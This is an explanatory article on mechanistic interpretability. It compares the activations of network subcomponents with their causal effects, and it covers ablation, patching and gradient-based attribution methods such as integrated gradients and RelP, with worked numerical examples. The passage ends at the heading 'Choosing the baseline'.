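# Interpreting neural networks through subcomponent activations weighted by causal importance

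## Background: the parts of a network and how they are altered

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through the calculations inside it. Researchers usually split a network into many small parts and measure each part's activation, which is how strongly it responds to a given input. A part can have a strong activation and still make no difference to the output. Some methods therefore scale or filter activations by an estimate of each part's causal effect, which is how much a chosen output changes when a researcher alters the part and lets the rest of the network run.

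A subcomponent is any internal part of a network that has its own activation. It can be a neuron, a feature from a learned dictionary, or a small piece of a weight matrix. All the methods assume the basic layout of a language model.

### The layout of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most current models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. For *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to take apart, with four layers and 67 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

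The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, here a list of 768 numbers. That vector begins the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds. A layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If $h$ is the residual stream on entry, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

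Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the final stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the blocks. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to split a predicted token's score into a sum of contributions, one from each block.

The blocks do their work with weight matrices, tables of parameters that turn one vector into another. Attention carries information between positions. Each attention block has several heads (six in the example model). A head uses a query matrix and a key matrix to compute how much weight to put on the current position and each earlier one, and a value matrix and an output matrix to compute what it adds to the residual stream as a result. The MLP treats every position separately:

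$$\text{MLP}(h') = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h') = \sum_u n_u w_u .$$

In the example model, $W_1$ turns 768 numbers into 3,072, and $W_2$ turns 3,072 numbers into 768. Between them, the model applies $\sigma$, a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the 3,072 outputs of $\sigma$ is the activation $n_u$ of one neuron, and $w_u$ is that neuron's column of $W_2$. Each neuron therefore adds the fixed vector $w_u$, multiplied by its activation $n_u$, to the residual stream.

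After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's logit. After "Paris is in", a competent model gives "France" a higher logit than "Italy". The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the logit for "France" is 2 higher than the logit for "Italy", "France" is about 7.4 times as probable.

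### Neurons

Neurons are the obvious place to start because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so the neurons' activations can't be rotated without generally changing the network's output. The residual stream can be rotated without changing the output if the matrices around it are rotated to match, so there is no special reason to expect any single number in the stream to be meaningful. Some neurons are easy to describe, such as the curve detectors in early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1.

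Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that fire on both "poetry" and "dice". Polysemanticity also occurs in attention heads, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), and in biological neurons.

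The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to compress five numbers into two and then reconstruct the five. Each number stood for a feature of some input, and errors on some features counted more than errors on others. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was mostly absent, it began to store the others too, along directions no longer at right angles to each other. This causes interference, because an active feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours. Interference does little harm if features seldom occur together, and the ReLU can filter out much of the noise. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more than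 two features.

It is less clear how far this carries over to large language models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis. They also point out that neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, because a feature may lie along a direction that mixes several neurons. Either way, a researcher who interprets neurons one at a time risks interpreting mixtures of features. This was the usual argument for abandoning neurons as the unit of analysis, though some recent work disputes how hard neurons are to interpret.

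### Dictionary features

If features lie along directions that mix neurons, one can try to learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train, with the original model frozen, to rebuild an activation vector $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

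Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second pushes most of the activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines how strongly feature $i$ responds, and column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature represents.

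A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. It can therefore stand in for the block's calculation, whereas an autoencoder only describes a vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders with the same kind of two-part loss. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders with 163,840 features each. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature helps predict the outputs of its own MLP block and later ones.

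Dictionary features tend to be easier to describe than neurons, but the reconstruction always leaves an error. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that these errors shift a model's next-token predictions much more than random noise does. The dictionary is also not unique. According to Barez and colleagues, two dictionaries whose training differs only in the random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. It seems safer to treat a dictionary feature as one workable description of the network's state than as an object that already existed in the network.

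### Rank-one pieces of a weight matrix

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, plus a remainder $\Delta$ that training keeps small:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each term $U_c V_c^\top$ is a parameter subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the incoming vector $\varphi$ with $V_c$ and outputs $U_c$ multiplied by the result. For example, if $V_c = (1,1)$, $U_c = (2,0)$ and $\varphi = (3,1)$, the dot product is 4 and the output is $(8,0)$. Bushnaq and colleagues define the subcomponent's activation as $\|U_c\|\,(V_c \cdot \varphi)$, which here is 8, the length of the output. This activation can be negative, unlike that of a dictionary feature.

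A matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, and the number needed equals its rank. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) allows more pieces than that, which leaves room for calculations in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 weight matrices in their model's layers into 38,912 pieces, and trained these together with an estimate of which ones the model needs for each input. About 10,000 pieces stayed in use, and on average about 205 counted as needed at each token position. One piece of a value matrix responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&".

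These pieces are appealing because they are the network's own parameters and add back up to them, whereas a transcoder is a substitute built from different parts. The same procedure works on attention. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined, most of the query and key pieces spread across several heads. However, the procedure does not eliminate polysemanticity. The team saw signs that some pieces served two unrelated purposes, one when the activation was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

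### Altering a subcomponent

Ablation means removing a subcomponent, wholly or partly, and running the rest of the network as usual. Researchers ablate a neuron by overwriting its activation $n_u$. They can ablate a dictionary feature by subtracting $z_i$ times its decoder column from the vector it helps to describe. To ablate a parameter subcomponent, they scale down its contribution to the weights, replacing $W$ with $W - (1-m)\,U_cV_c^\top$. Here $m$ runs from 0 (fully removed) to 1 (unchanged). A mask is a set of these values, one per subcomponent.

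When researchers ablate an activation, they replace it with a baseline, a value that represents its absence. The choice of baseline affects the result. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on some input and 2.8 on average. Replacing the activation with zero removes all 3.0, while replacing it with the average removes only 0.2, so the neuron may seem to do almost nothing. Both results are valid because they compare the input with different things. However, Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and random noise can push a network into states it never reaches on ordinary text, in which case the measured effect may be a poor guide to how the network normally operates.

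Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on another input. In the primer's example, a researcher runs a model on "Paris is in", copies the output of one MLP block, and inserts it during a run on "Rome is in". The prediction flips from "Italy" to "France". Ablation and patching share one formula for the effect on input $x$,

$$\text{effect} = M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } a \text{ replaced by } \tilde a),$$

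where $a$ is the original activation, $\tilde a$ its replacement, and $M$ any number computed from the output, such as the logit of "Italy". Removing a part tests whether the output needs it. Patching can also run the other way, with an activation from an intact run going into a run on a corrupted input, and that tests whether the part is enough to bring the behaviour back.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes, so it can be used to estimate the effect of replacing an activation without actually replacing it. For example, if the gradient of the "France" logit with respect to a neuron is 0.5, then raising the neuron's activation by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.05. The estimate holds for small changes but may not hold for complete removal, which is often a large change.

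Cross-entropy loss, one of two measures that compare whole outputs, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the only possible tokens are "France" and "Italy", with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the text continues with "France", the loss is $-\ln 0.88$, or about 0.13. An ablation that changes both probabilities to 0.5 raises the loss to 0.69. Bushnaq and colleagues' model has an average loss of 2.71 on text held back from training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in fifteen for the correct token.

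KL divergence compares the altered output with the original output, regardless of which token actually came next in the text. For original probabilities $P$ and altered probabilities $Q$, it is $\sum_i P_i \ln(P_i/Q_i)$, which is about 0.33 in the France and Italy case and zero when nothing changes. Zeroing all the decomposed weight matrices in the 67-million-parameter model gives a KL divergence of about 67. An ablation that only shuffles probability among wrong tokens raises the KL divergence but leaves the cross-entropy unchanged.

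### Naming a subcomponent from the inputs that activate it

The most common way of describing a subcomponent requires none of these operations. A researcher runs the network over a large body of text, collects the passages on which the subcomponent's activation is highest, and looks for what they have in common. If the passages all mention dates, the researcher labels the subcomponent "the dates feature". With tens of thousands of subcomponents to name, researchers now use another language model to do much of the reading.

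The practice takes little effort and often gives sensible labels, but it can mislead even about what a component responds to. Ferrando and colleagues cite a 2021 warning about "interpretability illusions", in which the passages that produce the strongest responses may suggest one meaning and those in the middle of the range another. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their automatic labels had missed two query pieces that respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a sequence, a pattern that is easy to overlook when reading excerpts for their meaning.

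A more serious problem is that a description of what activates a neuron may not capture the neuron's effect on the network. In 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL from text that strongly activated them. Ferrando and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues later tested such neurons and found that they had no causal influence over the concepts in their descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly treat the causes of a component's activation and its downstream effects as separate things to explain. Top-activating passages are evidence about the causes, but they do not show how the network uses the activation.

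## Being active and making a difference

In neuroscience, a cell's receptive field is the set of inputs it responds to, and its projective field is its effect on the cells that come after it. *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) introduced the term projective field while describing an artificial network that had learned to compute the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading. Units in the network had receptive fields much like those of certain neurons in the visual cortex. Most researchers thought those neurons detected edges or bars, and nobody had linked them with shading before. Anyone who saw only the units' receptive fields would have called them edge detectors and missed their role in computing curvature.

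A unit's activation measures how strongly the input drives it. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) define a unit's contribution as the combination of this and how much the unit then changes the output.

In language models too, being active and making a difference do not always coincide. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied dictionary features of Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens whose logits would rise most if the feature's decoder direction were passed directly to the model's final matrix. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much more probable the list's best-ranked token becomes when they strongly amplify the feature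 on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer and found few that scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it heavily, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81 and makes the model write about hair, yet none of its top-activating tokens were on its list of hair words. The scores miss some effects. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, possibly because they work through later features instead of promoting particular tokens directly.

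### A worked example

A very small calculation makes the distinction exact. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the activations of two subcomponents, and let the output be $y$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - 12), \qquad y = z + 4h_2 .$$

Suppose $h_1 = 10$ and $h_2 = 2$. Then $h_1 - 12$ is negative, so $z = 0$ and $y = 8$. Setting $h_1$ to zero leaves $y$ at 8, while setting $h_2$ to zero reduces $y$ to 0. If $h_1$ rises to 15, then $z = 3$ and $y = 11$, and setting $h_1$ to zero now lowers $y$ by 3.

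| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Loss from removing $h_1$ | Loss from removing $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 15 | 2 | 11 | 3 | 8 |

In both rows the larger activation has the smaller effect. The effect of $h_1$ also depends on the input. It is zero for any value up to 12, and from there each further unit of $h_1$ adds one to $y$. No fixed scaling of $h_1$ reproduces this, because the threshold comes after $h_1$ in the calculation and the activation carries no trace of it. (Multiplying $h_1$ by the gradient doesn't settle the matter either: at $h_1 = 15$ it would suggest an effect of 15.)

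### Four combinations of activation and effect

The simplest combination is a subcomponent that is active and needed for the output, like $h_2$ above. A clear case in the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is 1.attn.q:316, subcomponent 316 of the query matrix in layer 1. It matters on 96.7% of tokens. When they removed it, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been attending to them. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer made no visible difference to the average attention pattern, although an average can easily hide the effect of a subcomponent that matters on only a few tokens.

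A subcomponent can also be active without affecting the output, like $h_1$ when its value is 10. Melander and colleagues expect this to be common in image classifiers. A network needs to detect edges and textures to tell objects apart, but it also detects them in parts of the image unrelated to the object it identifies.

An active subcomponent may instead push the output down. If the 4 in the example were $-4$, then at $h_1 = 15$ and $h_2 = 2$ the output would be $-5$, and removing $h_2$ would raise it to 3. In the image classifier ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to its hidden units, activations are never negative. Melander and colleagues point out that the units' contributions can still be negative, so a highly active unit may count against the network's answer. A researcher who listed the most active units as the reasons for the answer would get the direction of such a unit's effect wrong.

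The remaining combination is awkward because the subcomponent is inactive, yet its inactivity makes a difference. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron can have a negative weight on a detector for the concept and another source of activation that keeps it active when the concept is missing. Their example is a classifier that recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of a snout typical of other dog breeds.

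They also built a small network by hand, modelled on a motion detector in the fruit fly. Its output is $n = \text{ReLU}(r - l)$, where $r$ is rightward motion and $l$ is leftward motion. With only rightward motion, say $r = 5$ and $l = 0$, the output is 5. With equal motion in both directions, $r = l = 5$, it is 0. On the first input $l$ is already zero, so ablating it to zero changes nothing, just as if $l$ had no connection to the output. Multiplying its activation by any estimate of its effect also gives zero. The dependence appears only when a researcher inserts an active value of $l$, for instance by patching it in from the second input.

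Hesse and colleagues found that two standard methods did not reveal the role of leftward motion in this network. One highlights the parts of an input that drove the output, and the other collects the inputs that activate the output most. Neither can show a feature that is absent from those inputs. To address this, they calculate what drives a class's score on images of other classes, and look for inputs that push a neuron as low as possible before its ReLU. They warn that a negative value found this way can be noise. Still, weighting activations by their effects won't find informative absences unless the researcher also examines inputs where the missing feature is present.

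### One verb in two settings

Parameter decomposition gives two signals for every piece at every token, which can be compared on real text. These are the piece's activation and its causal importance, a learned value from 0 (the model can do without the piece on this input) to 1 (it can't). Bushnaq and colleagues call both reasonable meanings of "active". The activation is local, whereas causal importance also reflects what happens later, including cases where other pieces suppress the effect of a strong response. They expect superposition to make more pieces respond on any input than the output needs.

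Their best example is 1.attn.q:308, another query piece in layer 1. It activates strongly on most forms of "to be" and on similar linking verbs such as "seems" and "remains", but its causal importance is high on only some of these verbs, typically those that follow "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a risk". It usually makes no difference after "she", "he" or "they", and it also makes none in "the challenge is enormous". Someone who looked only at its activations would label it a linking-verb detector and miss this distinction.

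The reason lies in how attention works. A query piece can affect the output only by changing where a head attends, and for that it needs a partner among the key pieces. Within one head, the attention score between the current token and an earlier one is a sum over pairs,

$$\text{score} = \sum_{q,k} a_q\, s_{qk}\, a_k ,$$

where $a_q$ is the activation of a query piece at the current token, $a_k$ is the activation of a key piece at the earlier token, and $s_{qk}$ is the strength of their interaction, which is fixed for a given head and distance between the tokens. Take an invented case with $a_q = 10$ and $s_{qk} = 0.5$. If the key piece has an activation of 6, the pair adds 30 to the score. If it has an activation of 0, the pair adds nothing, however strongly the query piece responds.

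The query piece 1.attn.q:308 interacts mainly with two key pieces. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". When none of these words has come earlier, the query piece has nothing to match. So the activation and the causal importance support different descriptions of the piece. The description based on causal importance is closer to what the piece does, which is to help the model register that a verb belongs to a phrase like "it is" or "there are".

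This description is slightly too simple. The match also occurs for an "it" in an earlier, unrelated sentence, and for "it" as an ordinary pronoun, as in "It is mine". The team noticed the pattern by reading examples, and they mention exceptions. Also, a trained network predicts the importance values, so they are not measured by removing the piece at each token. The explanation through key pieces makes the pattern much more believable than the examples alone would.

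In the same model, the subcomponent 2.mlp.up:401, from the first MLP matrix of layer 2, matters mainly on verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 19.1 on the first "like" and 12.7 on "do", with a causal importance of 1 on both. On the second "like", which isn't a verb, the activation is 2.9 and the importance is 0. The subcomponent evidently separates two uses of one word by their context, but the activations alone already show this, and a cutoff at 10 would have given the same result. Causal importance adds information only where the size of the activation doesn't predict it, as with 1.attn.q:308.

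### The argument for weighting by effect

The case for weighting activations by effect, when the aim is to explain an output, runs as follows:

1. An explanation of an output should identify the parts of the network on which the output depended.
2. A subcomponent's activation depends on the input and on the calculation leading up to it. Its effect on the output also depends on the calculation that follows.
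3. Equal activations can therefore have different effects, and a larger activation can have a smaller effect or one of the opposite sign.
4. A list of the most active subcomponents can thus include parts that made no difference and leave out parts that did.
5. Researchers can measure effects, or estimate them well enough to tell important parts from unimportant ones.
6. So an explanation of an output should select or weight activations by their effects.

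Everything before the claim about measurement is hard to dispute. The ReLU example alone refutes any rule that infers effects from activations. But it can't show how often effects and activations differ in real networks. If they seldom did, raw activations would be an adequate guide and would take little compute.

Work on steering suggests that the gap between a feature's activity and its effect is common enough to matter. Steering means pushing a model's text towards a concept, here by raising the activation of a dictionary feature. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of words from a feature's list in each generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. That test is partly circular, since the same list defines the output score. On AxBench, a steering benchmark from another team, their best cutoff raised the score of a 9-billion-parameter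 Gemma 2 model from 0.29 to 0.55 with features from layer 20, but only from 0.39 to 0.47 with features from layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best for producing it.

These results are only indirectly relevant to the argument, because steering measures the effect of increasing a feature's activation, often on text where the feature would have been inactive. An explanation of an existing output has to describe what the feature was doing without that intervention.

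The rest of the argument depends mostly on the claim that researchers can measure effects well enough. One difficulty is that effects don't always chain together, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls non-transitivity. Suppose $v = 13 + u$, and an output switches on whenever $v$ is above 12. With $u = 2$, removing $u$ changes $v$ from 15 to 13, and removing $v$ switches the output off. Yet removing $u$ leaves the output on. A researcher who measured each link separately might wrongly conclude that $u$ matters to the output. It's safer to measure the effect of $u$ on the output itself.

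Activations are still needed, because an effect shows that a part mattered but not what it was responding to. Without the activations of 1.attn.q:308 and its partner keys, we would know only that one piece of a query matrix makes a difference on certain tokens.

### Objections

The argument for weighting activations by causal importance concerns explanations of outputs. Activations without effects still seem informative about what a network represents. On "she is", the high activation of 1.attn.q:308 is good evidence that the model represents a linking verb, whether or not it later uses that information. Filtering would discard this evidence, so a researcher studying what information is present at some point in a network has good reason to keep the raw activations. In practice there is little need to choose, and Bushnaq and colleagues display both signals side by side.

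A second worry is that importance depends on which output the researcher picks. Melander and colleagues usually measure contributions to the highest logit, but their method can also use the sum of several top logits or the uncertainty of the whole prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues normally train causal importance against the model's predictions at every position in a text. To study why their model continues "The princess lost" with "her", they had to learn a new set of importance values for that prediction alone.

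Importance also depends on the baseline, which can change even the sign of an effect. In the ReLU example at $h_1 = 15$, replacing $h_1$ with 0 lowered $y$ by 3. Replacing it with 20 would instead raise $y$ from 11 to 16, so the effect is $-5$, and the same activation seems to hold the output down. The activation alone doesn't show what the output depended on, though it looks more objective because it requires no choice of output or baseline. "Why this output?" nearly always means "why this output and not some other?", and specifying the output and baseline makes that comparison explicit. Reporting an importance value without them can mislead readers.

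The most damaging objection is that filtering can hide parts that matter. Let $y = \max(a, b)$ with $a = b = 5$. Removing either $a$ or $b$ alone leaves $y$ at 5, but removing both takes it to 0. A researcher who tests one part at a time finds that neither matters, though together they account for the whole output. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* argues that methods based on altering parts of a network will systematically miss such causes.

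Testing parts in combination only partly solves the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues require that a model's output be preserved when any combination of its unimportant parts is removed, fully or partially. This rule catches two parts that cancel each other out, such as $+5$ and $-5$. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so the rule counts both as important. The rule is less effective for backups. In the $\max$ example, $y$ is 5 whatever happens to $b$, as long as $a$ stays in place, so the rule allows an importance of 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Training pushes importance values down where possible, which favors such an answer. The explanation then omits the backup, and the choice of which part counts as the backup is arbitrary.

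A filter can hide most of what shapes a model's prediction, as it did with the princess sentence. When Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of pieces that would produce "her" with everything else removed, they found one with only six members. Those six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But when an optimiser chose the most harmful way of partly restoring the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The researchers explain that the six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the pathways that lead to other words. When they required the set to withstand such harmful restoration from the start, 150 pieces remained.

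No filter is likely to remove this problem entirely. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the circuits they leave out as inactive are somewhat involved in the output, in ways that matter only under rare combinations of removals. They consider the omission worthwhile because it makes the description much shorter. This trade-off is reasonable for explaining one output on one input, but less so for predicting what happens after an edit. If someone deletes $a$ because the explanation attributed $y$ entirely to it, $y$ will still be 5.

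## Estimating the causal effect of an activation

If a baseline $\tilde a$ replaces an activation $a$, the activation's effect on the chosen output $M$ is

$$\Delta = M(a) - M(\tilde a).$$

Li and Janson (2024) define the operation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* so that every later component that reads the activation receives the new value. $\Delta$ therefore also includes effects that pass through many layers.

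Measuring effects by ablation takes a separate forward pass (a full run from input to output) for each activation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. That is too many to ablate one by one, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients and ablate only the few activations with the largest estimates.

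### Activation times gradient

A backward pass works from the output towards the input and computes the gradient of the output with respect to every activation in one go. If $M'(a)$ is this gradient, then for a small change in the activation

$$M(\tilde a) \approx M(a) + M'(a)\,(\tilde a - a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \approx (a - \tilde a)\,M'(a).$$

When the baseline $\tilde a$ is zero, the estimate is the activation times the gradient. When $\tilde a$ comes from a run on another prompt, the method is called attribution patching. It takes two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass, however many activations the network has. If $a$ is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, the product becomes a dot product.

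In the earlier example, $y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - 12) + 4h_2$ with $h_1 = 15$ and $h_2 = 2$, so $y = 11$. The gradients are 1 and 4, which gives estimates of 15 for $h_1$ and 8 for $h_2$. The 8 is exact because $y$ is linear in $h_2$. The 15 is much too high, since removing $h_1$ lowers $y$ by only 3, and the two estimates add up to 23, more than twice the output. The formula applies the slope at 15 all the way down to zero, but $y$ doesn't change with $h_1$ below 12. With a baseline of 13, the estimate for $h_1$ is 2, which is correct because the slope is constant between 13 and 15.

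For smooth functions, the largest part of the error usually has size $\tfrac12 |M''(a)|\,(a-\tilde a)^2$, so doubling the change in the activation makes it four times as big. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the rest of the network contributes far more to the curvature $M''$ than the neuron's own activation function does. The curvature of the whole calculation was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates using only the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

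### Saturation and cancellation

Gradients can also underestimate an activation's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the function is saturated, meaning that small changes in $x$ don't change the output, so both the gradient and activation times gradient are zero. Yet setting $x$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

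Attention saturates in the same way. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and one has a score 10 higher than the other. Softmax gives the higher-scoring token a weight of 0.99995, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score is about 0.000045. If a researcher patches in a query that makes the scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5, but the linear estimate of the fall is only 0.00045. Very small weights cause the same problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that making a small weight $\alpha$ large requires changing the score by roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is about 7 for a weight of 0.001.

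Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys whose effects are underestimated in this way in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights exactly with the new query or key, and use the gradient only for what comes afterwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a problem of cancellation, where an activation's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is $+10$ and the indirect effect is $-9$, the total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% reduces the estimated total to 0.01, which makes the activation look unimportant. To prevent this, they recompute the estimates several times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and average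 the absolute values.

They worry more about underestimates than overestimates, because a researcher who ablates the top candidates will soon discover which estimates were too high, but will never test a part near the bottom of the list. Their corrections can't guarantee that they haven't missed an important part, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining parts and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have overlooked.

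### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over the whole route from the baseline to the actual value. They applied it to a network's inputs, but it works equally well on a set of activations $h$ with baseline $\tilde h$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (h_i - \tilde h_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M\big(\tilde h + \alpha(h-\tilde h)\big)}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha .$$

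In the ReLU example with a zero baseline, $h_1$ moves from 0 to 15 and passes 12 when $\alpha = 0.8$. Its gradient is 0 for the first 80% of the route and 1 for the rest, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate for $h_1$ is $15 \times 0.2 = 3$. The gradient for $h_2$ is always 4, so its estimate is 8. The two estimates now sum to 11. For the saturated unit, the gradient is 1 for half of the route from 0 to 2, so the estimate is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is also right.

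The sum of 11 is an instance of completeness, the property that the values always add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = M(h) - M(\tilde h).$$

In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps, which introduces some error. Four equal steps in the example give $h_1$ a value of 3.75 instead of 3. Sundararajan and colleagues used between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per input.

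Integrated gradients can satisfy completeness and still give values that differ from ablation effects. Let $y = h_1h_2$ with $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 3$. Setting either activation to zero takes $y$ from 6 to 0, so the two ablation effects sum to 12. Integrated gradients gives each activation 3. Ablation measures how the output changes without a part, while integrated gradients divides the output among the parts, and when parts interact no single set of numbers can do both. A researcher could instead move one activation at a time along its route and compute the others as usual. The integral would then equal the exact ablation effect, but the values would no longer satisfy completeness, and one forward pass with the activation ablated would give the same number.

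Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from axioms, such as the requirement that two variables with interchangeable roles receive equal values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the claim that only this method satisfies these axioms, and they supply further sets of axioms that only it satisfies. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the route in advance. The axioms also don't specify the baseline.

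### Conductance and relevance propagation

Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the idea of integrated gradients to hidden units without choosing a baseline for each one. It moves the network's input from a baseline input to the real one and lets the activations follow. The value for a unit with activation $h$ is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

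This adds up the small changes in the output that pass through the unit along the way. If a layer carries all the information from input to output, its units' values also sum to the total change in the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation instead starts with the output and divides it among the parts of the network, layer by layer, according to fixed rules. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to patching. Its estimate is $(a-\tilde a)\,\rho$, where the coefficient $\rho$ replaces the gradient. To compute $\rho$, it runs an ordinary backward pass but treats certain quantities as constants.

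This can help with the activation function SiLU, which multiplies $x$ by a gate $s(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$ the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true slope there is 1.09, so the gradient estimate for the effect of setting $x$ to zero is 2.18. Holding the gate at 0.88 gives a slope of 0.88 and an estimate of 1.76, which is exact. The same approach helps with normalisation. Models repeatedly rescale the residual stream to a standard size, so shrinking the whole vector has almost no effect and the exact gradient in that direction is close to zero. Treating the scale as a constant keeps the gradient from vanishing in this way. Where two activations are multiplied together, another rule splits the relevance equally, so $h_1h_2 = 6$ gives 3 to each.

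However, the rules don't change the result in the ReLU example. Holding an open ReLU gate constant leaves a slope of 1, so $h_1$ still gets 15.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching in eight models. They used the indirect object identification task, in which the model must continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with true patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's gains were mostly smaller for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 Small attribution patching did slightly better on them. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, RelP's correlation was only 0.55 to 0.62, though attribution patching's was lower.

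Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. This is a serious fault when explaining which inputs mattered, but it seems less serious when studying a network's internals, because the way the network computes the function is then the subject. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared RelP with integrated gradients for selecting the neurons behind a behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. RelP with one backward pass did better than integrated gradients with ten in almost all their settings.

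### Choosing the baseline

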